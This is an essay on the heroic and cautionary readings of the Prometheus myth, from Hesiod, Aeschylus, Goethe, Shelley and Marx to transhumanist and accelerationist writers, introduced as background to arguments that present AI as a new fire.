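# The heroic Prometheus in arguments for AI: from Goethe, Shelley and Marx to AI as the new fire

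## The Greek myth and Goethe's defiant creator (antiquity to 1789)

Prometheus is the Titan of Greek myth who stole fire from the gods and gave it to humans. Many people who want artificial intelligence (AI) built describe it as a new fire, and one of them, Sam Altman of OpenAI, has accepted a comparison with Prometheus. People who argue this way tend towards techno-optimism, the belief that advancing technology is the main source of human progress and that societies should speed it up. Some are transhumanists, who want to use technology to extend human abilities and lifespan beyond their present biological limits. Others are close to accelerationism, a family of views, some left-wing and some pro-market, that all hold that technological change should go faster.

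Greek writers gave conflicting accounts of Prometheus. German and English poets in the decades around 1800 did much to make him the clear hero that arguments for AI draw on.

### The thief in Hesiod and on the stage

The oldest surviving account comes from Hesiod, a poet of the late eighth century BC, who told the story twice. In the *Theogony*, gods and mortals meet at Mecone to settle what each side is owed, and Prometheus divides an ox into two portions. He hides the good beef inside the stomach and wraps the bare bones in gleaming fat. Zeus, king of the gods, takes the fat, finds the bones, and angrily withholds fire from humans. They evidently had fire before, so Prometheus is returning it when he brings it to them in a hollow fennel stalk. Zeus then chains him and sends an eagle to eat his liver, which grows back every night. Zeus punishes humanity separately by having the smith god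 Hephaestus shape the first woman from clay.

In *Works and Days*, his other version of the myth, Hesiod names the first woman Pandora and gives her a jar. Prometheus has warned his brother Epimetheus to accept no gift from Zeus, but Epimetheus takes her in, and disease and sorrow escape from the jar while Hope stays under the lid. Hesiod adds that one day's labour would have fed a person for a year if Prometheus had never provoked Zeus. In this account humans end up much worse off, because they regain the fire they used to have but also get toil, illness and wives, whom Hesiod regards as an affliction.

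*Prometheus Bound*, a tragedy attributed to Aeschylus in antiquity, though many modern scholars think someone else wrote it, tells a different story with the same characters. The play opens with servants of Zeus fastening Prometheus to a rock. Left alone, he calls on the sky, the rivers and the earth to see what "the new commander of the blessed" has done to him. He has reason to feel betrayed, because he helped Zeus defeat the Titans, the previous generation of gods, even though he was a Titan himself. Once in power, Zeus planned to wipe out the human race, and only Prometheus opposed him.

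Fire is only part of what this Prometheus gave. In a long speech he describes early humans living like ants in sunless caves, then lists what he taught them: how to build houses, read the stars, count, write, yoke animals, sail, mix medicines, interpret omens and find metals underground. He says all human arts come from him. He also knows a secret that could bring Zeus down, a marriage that would produce a son stronger than his father. When Hermes, the gods' messenger, demands the secret, Prometheus refuses and is punished more harshly. The play leaves out Pandora and the trick with the meat, so someone who knew the myth only from the stage would not learn that humanity suffered for the theft.

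Later writers chose between two readings that come from these two versions. In the *heroic Prometheus*, which comes from the play, the theft of fire is a just gift to humanity and the punishment is tyranny. In the *cautionary Prometheus*, which comes from Hesiod, the theft oversteps a limit and brings disaster on the thief or on humanity.

Aeschylus's *Prometheus Bound* fits the heroic reading less neatly than its admirers tend to suggest. Hephaestus, who has to nail Prometheus to the rock, pities his kinsman and complains that Zeus, the new ruler, is hard-hearted, yet even he thinks Prometheus went too far. In another translation, he says Prometheus championed men "beyond the ordinance"; the Greek phrase means something like "beyond what is right". Prometheus also proudly tells the chorus that he planted blind hopes in mortals to stop them from foreseeing their deaths, which is odd for a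 bringer of knowledge. The play apparently belonged to a trilogy, and in the lost sequels Heracles frees Prometheus, who seems to have given up his secret and made peace with Zeus. Athenian audiences may well have seen the two reconciled, the ending Percy Shelley rejected in his 1820 drama.

Plato's dialogue *Protagoras* contains a variant that bears more directly on technology. Epimetheus hands out claws, fur and speed to the animals and has nothing left for humans, so Prometheus steals fire and technical skill to keep them alive. These gifts save the species only for a while, because people have no sense of how to live together. Whenever they gather in cities, they wrong one another and scatter again. Zeus, whom the tragedy makes a tyrant, has to send them reverence and justice, with an equal share for everyone.

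Prometheus does not make human beings in any of these texts. Other ancient writers say that he moulded them from clay. In a comic dialogue by Lucian, a Greek satirist of the second century AD, Hermes charges him with making humans, especially women, as well as with the trick with the meat and the theft of fire. Prometheus answers that he deserves dinners at public expense, the reward Socrates had proposed for himself at his trial. Eighteenth-century writers were more interested in Prometheus as the maker of humans than as the thief of fire.

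### A law-abiding maker and a man with a lightning rod

The third Earl of Shaftesbury, an English moral philosopher, brought Prometheus the potter into the theory of art. In *Soliloquy, or Advice to an Author* (1710), he complains that most of the people his contemporaries call poets merely have a knack for rhyme. He calls the real poet "a second Maker; a just Prometheus, under Jove" (the Roman Zeus). Like nature, such a poet forms a coherent, well-proportioned whole in which each part keeps its place.

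The Prometheus in that phrase is just, so he has stolen nothing, and he works under Jove, so he has no quarrel with him. An editor's note in a modernised text of Shaftesbury's *Advice to an Author* reads the phrase the same way, as creative like Prometheus but just and obedient. Shaftesbury also argues that knavery is a kind of dissonance, so a dishonest mind cannot have true judgement. Historians have often considered him the first modern champion of art's independence from everything else. Axelsson disputes this in *Shaftesbury om poetisk sanning och det naturliga samhället*, finding the Promethean idea of creativity tied throughout to Shaftesbury's picture of a natural political order. The creative Prometheus therefore entered modern thought as an obedient figure in a well-governed universe.

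The link between Prometheus and technology came about through the earthquake that destroyed much of Lisbon on 1 November 1755. Over the following months the philosopher Immanuel Kant, then a little-known teacher in Königsberg, wrote three essays on the causes of earthquakes. The last, *Continued observations on the earthquakes that have been experienced for some time*, came out in a local weekly on 10 and 17 April 1756. Most of it discusses rival theories. Some writers had blamed an alignment of the planets, or the Moon. Kant calculates the pull of these bodies and finds it far too weak.

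Near the end he turns to schemes for controlling earthquakes and calls Benjamin Franklin the Prometheus of modern times, the man who wanted to disarm the thunder. Franklin, the American printer and experimenter, had argued that lightning was electrical and that a pointed iron rod could lead it harmlessly away from a building. The comparison is natural because lightning is Zeus's weapon, and Franklin had found a way to take it from him.

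But Kant was using the myth as a caution when he linked Franklin's work on electricity to Prometheus. He groups Franklin with anyone who might want to put out the underground fires of Vulcan's workshop, and he treats all such projects as evidence that human boldness far exceeds human ability. They end, he writes, in a humbling reminder that man is never anything more than man. Later admirers repeated Kant's phrase without the sentence around it. A picture caption from Princeton University, for instance, cites Kant for a "heroic" Franklin who braves a dangerous charge to advance knowledge.

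### Goethe's poem

Between 1772 and 1774, in his early twenties, Johann Wolfgang von Goethe wrote a poem that broke with both of these versions. He belonged to the *Sturm und Drang* ("storm and stress"), a movement of young German writers who set feeling and individual genius above rules. The poem grew out of the same material as a play about Prometheus that he left unfinished.

The poem is a single speech by Prometheus to Zeus, with no narrator and no reply. Prometheus begins by ordering Zeus to cover his sky with cloud and practise his thunderbolts on oaks and mountaintops, like a boy knocking the heads off thistles. He tells Zeus that he must still leave standing the earth, the hut he did not build, and the hearth "whose glow you envy me".

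Prometheus then mocks the gods and declares that he knows nothing under the sun poorer than they are. They feed their majesty, he says, on the breath of prayers and on what Goethe calls *Opfersteuern*, sacrifices levied like a tax, and they would starve if children and beggars were not such hopeful fools. These gods depend on human belief and are weaker than the Zeus of the tragedy, who could at least crush his enemies.

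The complaint then becomes personal, as Prometheus accuses Zeus of neglect. As a child, when he did not know where to turn, he looked up to the sun as if there were an ear above it to hear him and a heart like his own to pity him, but nobody answered. His own heart, he says, helped him against the Titans and saved him from death and slavery, yet it was naive enough to glow with thanks towards the sleeper overhead. He asks why he should honour Zeus, who never eased the pain of anyone with a burden or dried the tears of anyone afraid.

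In Richard Stokes's translation of Goethe's *Prometheus* the poem ends with the speaker at work:

> Here I sit, making men
> In my own image

Prometheus's humans are to be a race like him, which will suffer and weep, enjoy itself and be glad, and ignore Zeus, as he does. German readers would have recognized the Bible here. In Luther's translation of Genesis, God proposes to make humans as "an image that shall be like us", and Goethe keeps the grammar while changing "us" to "me". The lines about childhood open with "when I was a child", a phrase from Luther's translation of Saint Paul. Paul goes on to say that a grown man puts away childish things, which for Goethe's Prometheus means prayer. Zeus therefore also represents the Christian God, which explains much of the trouble the poem later caused.

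Goethe's poem never narrates the theft of fire, and it omits the fennel stalk, the rock and the eagle. The only fire in it is on Prometheus's own hearth, and Zeus covets it. This reverses the ownership in the myth, where humans have fire because Prometheus stole it from the gods. However good the reasons, a theft leaves a debt or at least a grievance. Goethe's Prometheus built his own house, saved his own life and makes his own people, so he owes the gods nothing and doesn't need their permission.

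That is a strong idea, but it has little to do with technology. The only equipment in the poem is a hut, a hearth and some clay, and Prometheus does not promise to improve his creatures' lives. They will weep as he has wept. He also recognises limits. He says that almighty Time and eternal Fate, "my masters and yours", forged him into a man, and Zeus loses his authority because he too is subject to them. A reader has to skip those lines to conclude that nothing limits what humans can do.

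The ending also leaves open whether the new race will disregard Prometheus. If it really is like its maker, it should feel as free to disregard him as he feels to disregard Zeus.

### Jacobi's indiscretion, and "Ganymed"

Goethe did not publish the poem, but copies circulated among friends, and one reached the philosopher Friedrich Heinrich Jacobi. In July 1780 Jacobi visited Gotthold Ephraim Lessing, the most admired critic and playwright of the German Enlightenment. The morning after they first met, Jacobi gave him the poem to read while he finished some letters. By Jacobi's account, he expected Lessing to be shocked, but Lessing replied that the poem's point of view was his own. Lessing said that the orthodox ideas of God were no longer for him and that he knew only *hen kai pan*, Greek for "one and all".

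Jacobi took this as a confession of Spinozism. Baruch Spinoza, the seventeenth-century Dutch philosopher, had identified God with nature as a whole, which left no divine person to hear a prayer. Most Germans of the time equated his name with atheism. After Lessing died in 1781, his friend Moses Mendelssohn planned a book in his honour. Jacobi wrote to Mendelssohn about the conversation, and in 1785 he published the correspondence with the poem. He did not have Goethe's permission and gave neither the poem's title nor its author. The poem was on a separate leaf that a cautious owner could remove.

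Jacobi argued that philosophy, if it is consistent, leads to Spinoza and so to atheism, and he used the poem as evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Heinrich Jacobi*, he was also a critic of the *Sturm und Drang* who wrote two novels about the difficulty of reconciling individualism with social obligation, and he later saw the destruction of the French Revolution as the practical counterpart of the philosophers' nihilism. Contrary to his aim, his book set off a quarrel, known as the pantheism controversy, that made Spinoza respectable and then fashionable. In his autobiography, Goethe compared the poem to the priming powder for an explosion.

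Goethe's "Prometheus" is a poor statement of Spinoza's philosophy, whatever Lessing saw in it. Prometheus and Zeus are two separate persons with separate property, and nothing in the speech suggests that all things are one. Lessing could still share the poem's refusal of a god who sits above the world and expects thanks. The other half of his creed, the "one and all", is much closer to "Ganymed", a poem Goethe wrote in the same years.

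When Goethe finally published "Prometheus" under his own name in 1789, he placed it beside "Ganymed". In the myth, Ganymede is the beautiful boy whom Zeus carries off to Olympus. Goethe's Ganymed speaks to the spring morning, which glows around him like a lover. He lies in the grass, hears the nightingale call and longs to go up, though he does not know where. The clouds that Prometheus told Zeus to hide behind bend down to fetch the boy. He rises "embracing, embraced", so that the difference between acting and yielding disappears.

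An online commentary on *Prometheus* explains the pairing of "Prometheus" and "Ganymed" by Goethe's view of life as a pulse, in which self-assertion and loss of self alternate like the heart's contraction and expansion. On that view, the defiance is real, but it is one of two alternating phases. Goethe continued to print the poems together, with "Prometheus" first, so readers went from the maker's last boast to Ganymed rising to the breast of Zeus, the "all-loving father".

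## Shelley and Marx make Prometheus a liberator (1813 to 1867)

Goethe's Prometheus defies Zeus on his own behalf. Over the next two generations, the English poet Percy Bysshe Shelley and the young Karl Marx turned that defiance into a fight to free humanity from its rulers and gods. Shelley at first blamed Prometheus, and neither writer used him mainly to praise invention.

### The fire that cooked the meat

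In 1813, aged twenty, Shelley privately printed *Queen Mab*, a radical poem with long prose notes. He issued one of the notes separately that year as *A Vindication of Natural Diet*, a pamphlet in favour of vegetarianism. In it he treats the Prometheus myth as the garbled memory of a real event. Prometheus stands for the human race, which at some point learned to cook. Cooking hid the horrors of the slaughterhouse from people who would otherwise have found meat disgusting, and the vulture that tears at Prometheus's liver stands for the disease that followed. Tyranny, superstition, commerce and inequality came in with it. Shelley credits this interpretation to a vegetarian friend named Newton, and he cites Hesiod on the healthy age before the theft of fire.

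Prometheus is a cautionary figure here, and Shelley's medical evidence for the warning is poor. He reports that seventeen people had lived on the diet for seven years without a death, and he is sure that Napoleon could never have seized a throne if he had come from a line of vegetable eaters. But Shelley does not ask anyone to give up fire. He writes that the steps taken "are irrevocable", and that the whole of human science comes down to one question: how to keep the benefits of civilisation and get rid of its evils. In 1813 he thought that giving up meat and alcohol would go a long way towards answering it.

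Two people close to Percy Shelley took up the myth before he returned to it. Lord Byron's short poem "Prometheus" (1816) honours the Titan for his kindness to mortals and for an endurance they can imitate. Shelley's wife, Mary, gave her novel *Frankenstein* (1818) the subtitle "The Modern Prometheus", which refers more to the Prometheus who made humans from clay than to the one who stole fire. Her young scientist brings a body to life, abandons it in horror and loses almost everyone he loves to its revenge.

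### *Prometheus Unbound*

Shelley wrote much of his drama *Prometheus Unbound* in Rome, among the overgrown ruins of the Baths of Caracalla, and published it in 1820. He took the title from the lost Greek sequel but rejected its ending. In the preface he says he was "averse from a catastrophe so feeble" as a peace between humanity's champion and its oppressor. The only figure he finds comparable to Prometheus is Satan in Milton's *Paradise Lost*, who also resists an all-powerful ruler. But Satan is ambitious, envious and vengeful, and readers learn to excuse these faults because he has suffered so much. Shelley wanted a rebel who needed no such excuses, and he calls Prometheus "the type of the highest perfection of moral and intellectual nature".

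Even so, this Prometheus has a wrong to correct in Act I. Long ago he cursed Jupiter, as Shelley calls Zeus, but after three thousand years hanging on a cliff he pities him. "I hate no more," he says, "As then ere misery made me wise." He wants to take the curse back but cannot remember the words, and the Earth, who treasures them, dares not repeat them where Jupiter might hear. So he calls up Jupiter's phantom and makes it recite the curse. After hearing it, he repents and says he wishes no living thing to suffer pain.

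The Earth mistakes this for surrender and begins to wail. Mercury, the gods' messenger, arrives with a pack of Furies and urges Prometheus to trade his secret, which could bring Jupiter down, for his release. Prometheus refuses, even when Mercury offers him a life of pleasure among the gods. He has given up hatred but still resists. A Fury then torments him by describing the state of the humans he tried to help. She tells him that good people lack power, powerful people lack goodness, wise people lack love, and loving people lack wisdom. If she is right, giving people more power will not cure these faults.

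In Act II, Scene 4 of Shelley's *Prometheus Unbound*, Asia, the sea nymph whom Prometheus loves, goes down to the cave of Demogorgon, a shapeless power beneath the world, to ask who is responsible for evil. He answers in riddles, and she supplies most of the history herself. Saturn, the first ruler, kept knowledge and power from his subjects. Prometheus then gave Jupiter wisdom and the rule of heaven on one condition: "Let man be free". Jupiter broke it and sent famine, toil and disease. The liberator had given the tyrant his power, with no means of holding him to the condition.

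Prometheus gives his gifts to humanity afterwards, to try to repair the damage. Asia's list of them follows the one in the Greek tragedy and adds speech, which "created thought". Prometheus tames fire as if it were a beautiful beast of prey. Shelley also reverses his argument of 1813, because disease now comes from Jupiter and Prometheus's herbs put it to sleep. Yet Asia calls all these gifts "alleviations". She says that science struck the thrones of earth and heaven, which "shook, but fell not", and that human beings remain wretched even though they see, like a god, that what they have made is glorious.

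In Act III Demogorgon brings Jupiter down, again without any invention. Jupiter is celebrating on his throne, with only the human soul left to subdue, and he expects his newly begotten child to subdue it. Demogorgon arrives, tells Jupiter that he is the child, and drags him into the abyss. Jupiter pleads for Prometheus to judge him, because Prometheus would be kinder. Shelley never fully explains why Jupiter falls at this point, but it happens after Prometheus has withdrawn the curse and Asia has gone to Demogorgon. The usual reading is that forgiveness and love make the fall possible.

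In *Prometheus Unbound*, Hercules unties Prometheus, who retires with Asia to a cave, where they will talk, make music and enjoy whatever new arts humans think of. A spirit who has flown over the earth reports that he was disappointed to see so little outward change, until he noticed that the thrones were empty and that nobody fawned or trampled on anyone. People are now "Equal, unclassed, tribeless, and nationless", but they remain subject to "chance, and death, and mutability". The spirit calls these "clogs", without which humanity might soar above the highest star. Shelley evidently felt them as a burden, but he did not abolish them, which separates him from *Prometheanism*, the view that no limit fixed in advance bounds what humans may make of themselves and their world.

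The drama originally ended there. Shelley added Act IV some months later, and it contains the lines that a believer in technology would want to quote. The Earth sings about liberated humanity:

> The lightning is his slave; heaven's utmost deep
> Gives up her stars

Man counts those stars like sheep, rides the storm, and leaves the abyss with no secrets. Spirits from the human mind set off into the depths of space "to colonize". They sing that they will build a world there modeled on the new human one, and that "our work shall be called the Promethean".

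### Mastery of nature, and who is fit for it

Shelley can look like a techno-optimist because his ideal world includes science and the mastery of nature, and he doesn't suggest that people should return to a simpler life. Kant had called Franklin a modern Prometheus to warn against overconfidence, but in Shelley's ideal world people control lightning and no one is harmed.

But the order of events counts against that reading. Lightning becomes humanity's slave only after hatred, fear and pain have left humanity. A few lines earlier in the fourth act of *Prometheus Unbound*, Shelley describes the human will as a ship in a storm, "ill to guide", with love at the helm. Demogorgon closes the play by admitting that tyranny could get loose again. He says it would be defeated by gentleness, virtue, wisdom and endurance, and by the strength to forgive terrible wrongs and defy a power that seems absolute.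 He does not mention any of the arts on Asia's list.

Some of Shelley's language is uncomfortable. Man compels the elements "with adamantine stress", and Prometheus's chains were made of adamant. The Earth compares this control to the sun ruling the planets "with a tyrant's gaze". A suspicious reader could conclude that man has replaced Jupiter as tyrant, with nature as his subject. This does not seem to have troubled Shelley, since the Earth sings these lines herself and is overjoyed.

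Shelley was troubled by what machines were doing in England. In 1821 he drafted a reply to his friend Thomas Love Peacock, who had argued, half in jest, that poetry was useless in an age of practical knowledge. Shelley answers in the *Defence of Poetry* that people already know more than they can use well, and have more scientific and economic knowledge than they can square with a just distribution of the goods it multiplies. He argues that labour-saving inventions have made the rich richer and the poor poorer, that discoveries which should have lightened Adam's curse of labour have made it heavier, and that "man, having enslaved the elements, remains himself a slave".

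Shelley thinks people lack "the creative faculty to imagine that which we know". He calls this faculty poetry, in a sense much wider than verse, and says it fetches "light and fire from those eternal regions" which calculation cannot reach. The fire had been a cooking fire in 1813, but by 1821 a poet brings it down from heaven, and engineers are among those who need it.

So Shelley wanted the powers he describes in Act IV but did not think technology was the main source of progress. He expected that people who gained such powers before changing morally would use them as England was using its machines. The practical weakness in his position is that he says little about how to bring about the moral change, beyond recommending poetry and patience. Someone impatient with suffering might reasonably prefer to start with medicine.

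### Marx's saint and martyr

Marx took up Prometheus in 1841, when he was twenty-two and finishing a doctoral dissertation on two Greek theories of atoms. Epicurus had taught that atoms swerve from a straight line as they fall, and Marx saw in this a picture of individual freedom. He also admired Epicurus for refusing to join other Greek philosophers in worshipping the heavenly bodies.

In the foreword to *The Difference Between the Democritean and Epicurean Philosophy of Nature*, Marx uses Prometheus to speak for philosophy. He writes that philosophy adopts the Titan's confession, "I hate the pack of gods", as its own and directs it against all gods in heaven and on earth "who do not acknowledge human self-consciousness as the highest divinity". Some people were pleased that philosophy had lost its standing with the authorities. Marx answers them with Prometheus's reply to Hermes that he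 would rather serve the rock than be an obedient boy to Zeus. The foreword ends by calling Prometheus "the most eminent saint and martyr in the philosophical calendar".

Marx attributes the hatred of the gods here to philosophy, though readers often take the passage as his portrait of himself. He quotes only Prometheus's defiance, in Aeschylus's Greek, and does not mention fire, tools or the long list of arts. He takes nothing from Shelley, whose Prometheus had deliberately given up hatred.

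"Self-consciousness" was a watchword of the Young Hegelians. These radical followers of the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel thought that human beings had invented their gods and could free themselves by understanding this. Marx's best-known sentence about Prometheus belongs to this philosophy. Less than four years later, according to *The realization of philosophy*, one of the Gifford lectures on religion, he rejected the philosophy of self-consciousness as one more piece of Hegelian speculation. He now thought that criticism alone would not get rid of religion and that people had to overthrow the social relations that produced it.

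Few of Marx's contemporaries can have read the foreword. *Footnotes to Volume 1 of Marx Engels Collected Works* records that he received his degree from the University of Jena on 15 April 1841 and wrote the foreword for a printed edition that he never managed to publish.

Someone else cast Marx himself as Prometheus. By the autumn of 1842 he was editing the *Rheinische Zeitung*, a liberal newspaper in Cologne. IISG's *Prussian censorship and Karl Marx's brief career as an editor* dates the decision to close it to 19 January 1843, at a meeting the king of Prussia attended. The ban was to take effect on 1 April. Marx complained in a letter to Arnold Ruge on 25 January that in the meantime a second censor was checking the first one's work and the police were searching each issue for anything un-Christian or un-Prussian.

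In February an anonymous artist in Düsseldorf published a lithograph called *Der gefesselte Prometheus* ("Prometheus Bound"). It shows Marx chained to a printing press while the Prussian eagle tears at him and a squirrel, a pun on the name of the Prussian minister Eichhorn, controls the press. Dagios (2023), in *Karl Marx como Prometeu*, reads the print as an attack on the government and a tribute to an editor who stood up for a free press. He traces its imagery to the Romantics, who had made Prometheus a political figure. They are a more likely source than Marx's foreword, which was still in manuscript. The print and the foreword are strikingly similar, but both seem to draw on images available to any educated German of the 1840s.

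### The worker on the rock

Marx's later references to Prometheus are less solemn and have more to do with economics. In his 1844 Paris notebooks, he recalls that Aeschylus's Prometheus counted a house full of light among his great gifts, and remarks that workers in city cellars have lost it again.

Three years later, in *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847), Marx made fun of the Prometheus of Pierre-Joseph Proudhon, the French socialist, who had used the name for society as a whole. Proudhon's Prometheus comes out of nature and starts work. On the second day he divides his labour and produces ten times as much, then he invents machines and grows richer still. Proudhon wanted to show that labour always leaves a surplus. Marx replied that this Prometheus does not exist, and that without the relations between workers and capitalists, or between farmers and landlords, he is only a ghost without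 arms or legs. Marx cited figures by which a working day in Britain produced twenty-seven times as much in 1840 as in 1770, and asked why, on Proudhon's reasoning, the English worker was not twenty-seven times as rich. The same question applies to any story in which "humanity" receives a gift, because the story leaves out who gets what.

In the first volume of *Capital* (1867), Marx compares the worker to the chained Prometheus, bound in part by the machinery that was supposed to be the Titan's gift. He argues that as capital accumulates and machinery replaces labour, a pool of unemployed people forms, and their competition for jobs keeps those in work poorly paid and obedient. This law, he writes, rivets the worker to capital more firmly than the wedges of Hephaestus held Prometheus to the rock.

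### Was Marx a Promethean?

Marx never held Prometheus up as a model inventor, but critics who accuse him of believing in unlimited human mastery over nature usually call that belief "Promethean". The Polish philosopher Leszek Kołakowski, a former Marxist, made the best-known version of this charge in *Main Currents of Marxism* (1976–78). He identified a Promethean motif in Marx's thought, a faith in humanity's boundless power to create itself, alongside a Romantic motif and a determinist one. He complained that Marx hardly noticed the body. In Marx's theory, he argued, birth, illness, ageing and death do not seem to matter, and geography scarcely limits people.

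Ecological critics made a related case. Ted Benton, in "Marxism and Natural Limits" (1989), argued that Marx modelled all labour on the workshop, where a craftsman reshapes passive material. A farmer instead tends a process that depends on soil and weather, and a theory built on the workshop will underrate such conditions. Marx's own writing supports the charge. In the *Communist Manifesto* (1848), he and Friedrich Engels listed steam power, railways, telegraphs and the clearing of whole continents with obvious admiration, and left-wing accelerationists later appealed to this side of him. In notebooks of 1857–58, he wrote that one of capital's civilising effects is to make people stop revering nature as a power and treat it as an object of use.

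The American sociologist John Bellamy Foster rejects the charge altogether. In *Marx's Ecology* (2000), he points out that Marx admired Prometheus as a rebel and a bringer of enlightenment, and attacked Proudhon's Prometheus, who piles up machines. Foster takes his main evidence, however, from Marx's study of the chemist Justus von Liebig rather than from the myth. Liebig had shown how crops draw nutrients out of the soil. Marx argued that under capitalism, food and fibre go to the cities and their nutrients never return to the fields, so large-scale farming robs the soil as well as the worker. Foster calls this break in the exchange between society and nature the "metabolic rift", and he finds an ecological outlook throughout Marx's work.

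Kohei Saito, a Japanese philosopher who has worked on Marx's unpublished notebooks, concedes more to the critics. In *Karl Marx's Ecosocialism* (2017) he accepts that the younger Marx was often optimistic about what technology could do for harvests. He dates the change in Marx's view to the 1860s, when Marx read Liebig's later work and then Carl Fraas, who had studied how clearing forests altered the climate of ancient civilisations. In *Marx in the Anthropocene* (2023) Saito goes well beyond Foster and argues that Marx ended his life as a "degrowth communist", who no longer thought that a free society required ever-growing production.

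Saito's view that Marx changed his mind explains the *Manifesto* better than Foster's reading, which requires the text to mean something other than it appears to. Saito's final step is harder to accept, because it depends on excerpts, letters and drafts in which Marx never sets out a programme of degrowth. Neither of them fully answers another objection to the ecological defence, that Marx could see the damage done to the soil and still expect a better-organised society to master the problem. In the third volume of *Capital*, which Engels published after Marx's death, Marx looks forward to producers who bring their exchange with nature under collective control instead of letting it rule them as a blind power. Foster takes this as a promise of careful stewardship, but the passage also fits Kołakowski's reading of Marx.

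## Prometheus in transhumanist and accelerationist writing (1923 to 2025)

In a 1923 talk, *Daedalus; or, Science and the future*, the Cambridge biochemist J. B. S. Haldane said that "the chemical or physical inventor is always a Prometheus", because people have greeted every great invention, from fire to flying, as an insult to some god. Transhumanists, left-wing accelerationists and free-market techno-optimists have all written about Prometheus since. Their writing often draws less on Goethe, Shelley and Marx than the resemblance suggests.

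### Haldane and the transhumanists

Haldane thought that new inventions in biology provoke disgust, while those in physics and chemistry provoke charges of blasphemy. His example is milking a cow, which seems natural now but would seem indecent to anyone who had never heard of it. He expected people to get used to stranger things, including babies grown outside the womb.

Haldane also complained that sentimental interest in Prometheus had drawn attention away from Daedalus, the craftsman who made wings and, Haldane joked, succeeded in experimental genetics by producing the Minotaur, half man and half bull. Daedalus caused the death of a son of Zeus, but no god struck him with a thunderbolt or chained him to a rock. A rebel like Prometheus needs a god to defy, but Haldane calls Daedalus the first modern man and the first to show that a scientific worker "is not concerned with gods".

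Haldane raises an objection that Shelley would have recognised, that man armed with science is "like a baby with a box of matches". Shelley wanted people to change morally before they controlled the lightning. Haldane replies that having the power forces people to change. He says idealists had preached against war for centuries without effect, and then chemists and engineers made war so terrible that governments had to set up the League of Nations. He thought it might take another world war or two to convert the majority. This works only if enough people survive the wars, and Haldane admits that nobody can tell whether they will.

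He praises Shelley elsewhere in the talk as one of the last English poets to keep up with chemistry. But he names no poet when he mentions Prometheus, so we can only guess that he was drawing on Shelley's drama.

Haldane's link to modern transhumanism is firmer. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom quotes Haldane's lines about the inventor as an early comment on what people now call the "yuck factor". He adds that Haldane's essay sold very well and set off a debate. Bertrand Russell answered it in 1924 with *Icarus*, which warned that without more kindliness, technology would mainly help people harm one another.

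Bostrom also tells the myth, in two sentences. Prometheus stole fire, "thereby permanently improving the human condition", and Zeus punished him severely. Bostrom leaves out Pandora, so humans come out ahead, as they do in the Greek tragedy. He offers the story as evidence that the Greeks had mixed feelings about ambition, not as a call to revolt. He traces transhumanism instead to Renaissance humanism and the Enlightenment. He treats Romanticism as part of the reaction against the Enlightenment, which puts Shelley, who did much to make Prometheus a hero in English, on the opposing side. Allen Porter, writing in the *Journal of Medicine and Philosophy*, suspects that transhumanists claim esteemed ancestors partly to reassure critics who fear a break between humans and whatever comes after them.

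Simon Young, a pianist, was more fervent in *Designer Evolution: A Transhumanist Manifesto* (2006). The book's blurb, which the Italian site transumanisti.it reproduces, is a call for the people of the world to unite because they have "nothing to lose but [their] biological chains". The chains come from the end of the *Communist Manifesto* rather than from the Prometheus myth. Young does discuss Prometheus, but a reviewer for the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* lists the Titan among some fifty topics, including Star Trek and Prozac, and judges that the book cannot treat any of them at length.

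Günther Anders, a German-Jewish philosopher who had fled the Nazis, saw the wish to be rid of biology as "Promethean shame", the embarrassment that humans, who are born and die, feel when they compare themselves with machines that have no such limits. An essayist in Triple Ampersand (2025) argues that this diagnosis still holds in the age of biohacking.

Opponents of human enhancement have used Prometheus as readily as its supporters. In *Prometheus on dope* (2013), Trijsje Franssen studied the dispute over drugs and other enhancements in sport. Supporters depict the athlete as creative and brave, while opponents depict the athlete as overambitious and determined to defy human limits. Prometheus often appears in both the heroic and the cautionary portrayals.

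Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard and the best-known opponent, objects that enhancement expresses a "Promethean" drive to mastery. He fears it will close people to what he calls the unbidden, the things in life that nobody chose, and leave them nothing to affirm except their own wills. *Mastery Without Mystery* (Guy Kahane, 2011) answers that the value of the unbidden cannot support this objection. Sandel had said that a person could hold this value without believing in God, but Kahane argues that it is not even fully compatible with such belief, presumably because a believer thinks God chose what happens. A blogger at the Oxford Uehiro Centre adds that Prometheus is an odd emblem of mastery, since he took away people's knowledge of the future, which would have helped them master nature.

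### A politics of maximal mastery

Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek, two young left-wing theorists in Britain, made a slogan of "Promethean", the word Sandel had used as a reproach. Their *Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013) calls for a "Promethean politics of maximal mastery over society and its environment". They argue that capitalism now holds technology back, and that the left should take over the existing infrastructure for common use instead of smashing it. They criticize what they call folk politics, meaning local projects, direct action and leaderless assemblies, as too small for problems like climate change. They write that nobody can predict a society like clockwork, so by "mastery" they mean working with probabilities and correcting course along the way.

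Williams and Srnicek name Marx as a model accelerationist, together with Nick Land, a British philosopher who wanted capitalism to run on beyond human control. Their documented debt to Marx is to his economics, above all his claim that the way a society organises production can come to restrict what it is able to produce. They do not use Marx's Prometheus, the saint and martyr of his dissertation.

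*A Marxist heresy?*, in *Radical Philosophy*, argues that the manifesto's best idea has little to do with acceleration. The idea is to take over the machines and use them differently, which Marxists had long wanted to do and which doesn't require speeding anything up. That reading seems right, and it makes the manifesto easier to defend than if it is read as a call for acceleration.

Ray Brassier's *Prometheanism and its Critics* (2014) made the philosophical case for the slogan a year later. Brassier begins by asking what people, as a species, should do with time, and says that giving up on the future means giving up the project of the Enlightenment. He defines Prometheanism as the view that there is "no reason to assume a predetermined limit" to what people can achieve or to how they can transform themselves. He calls Marx its great modern representative. Kołakowski also read Marx as a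 Promethean, but he deplored the Prometheanism that Brassier admires.

His main opponent is Jean-Pierre Dupuy, a French philosopher who had written about the ethics of nanotechnology and the sciences converging with it. Drawing on Martin Heidegger and Hannah Arendt, Dupuy argues roughly that a human life depends on a fragile balance between the conditions people make and those they are given, such as birth, suffering and death. In his view, sciences that treat a person as a very complicated machine promise to turn the given conditions into things people make, which would destroy the balance. It would also leave people without any standpoint from which to say how they ought to live, because a machine only has properties.

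Brassier replies by asking why anyone should have to keep the balance. O'Sullivan, in *Accelerationism, Prometheanism and Mythotechnesis*, thinks this question is what makes Brassier's essay bold. A correct proportion between the given and the made would make sense if someone had set it, but Brassier doubts that the world "was made at all". If nobody made it, then the present rates of birth and death are just how things turned out, and Dupuy has kept a religious prohibition without the God who issued it.

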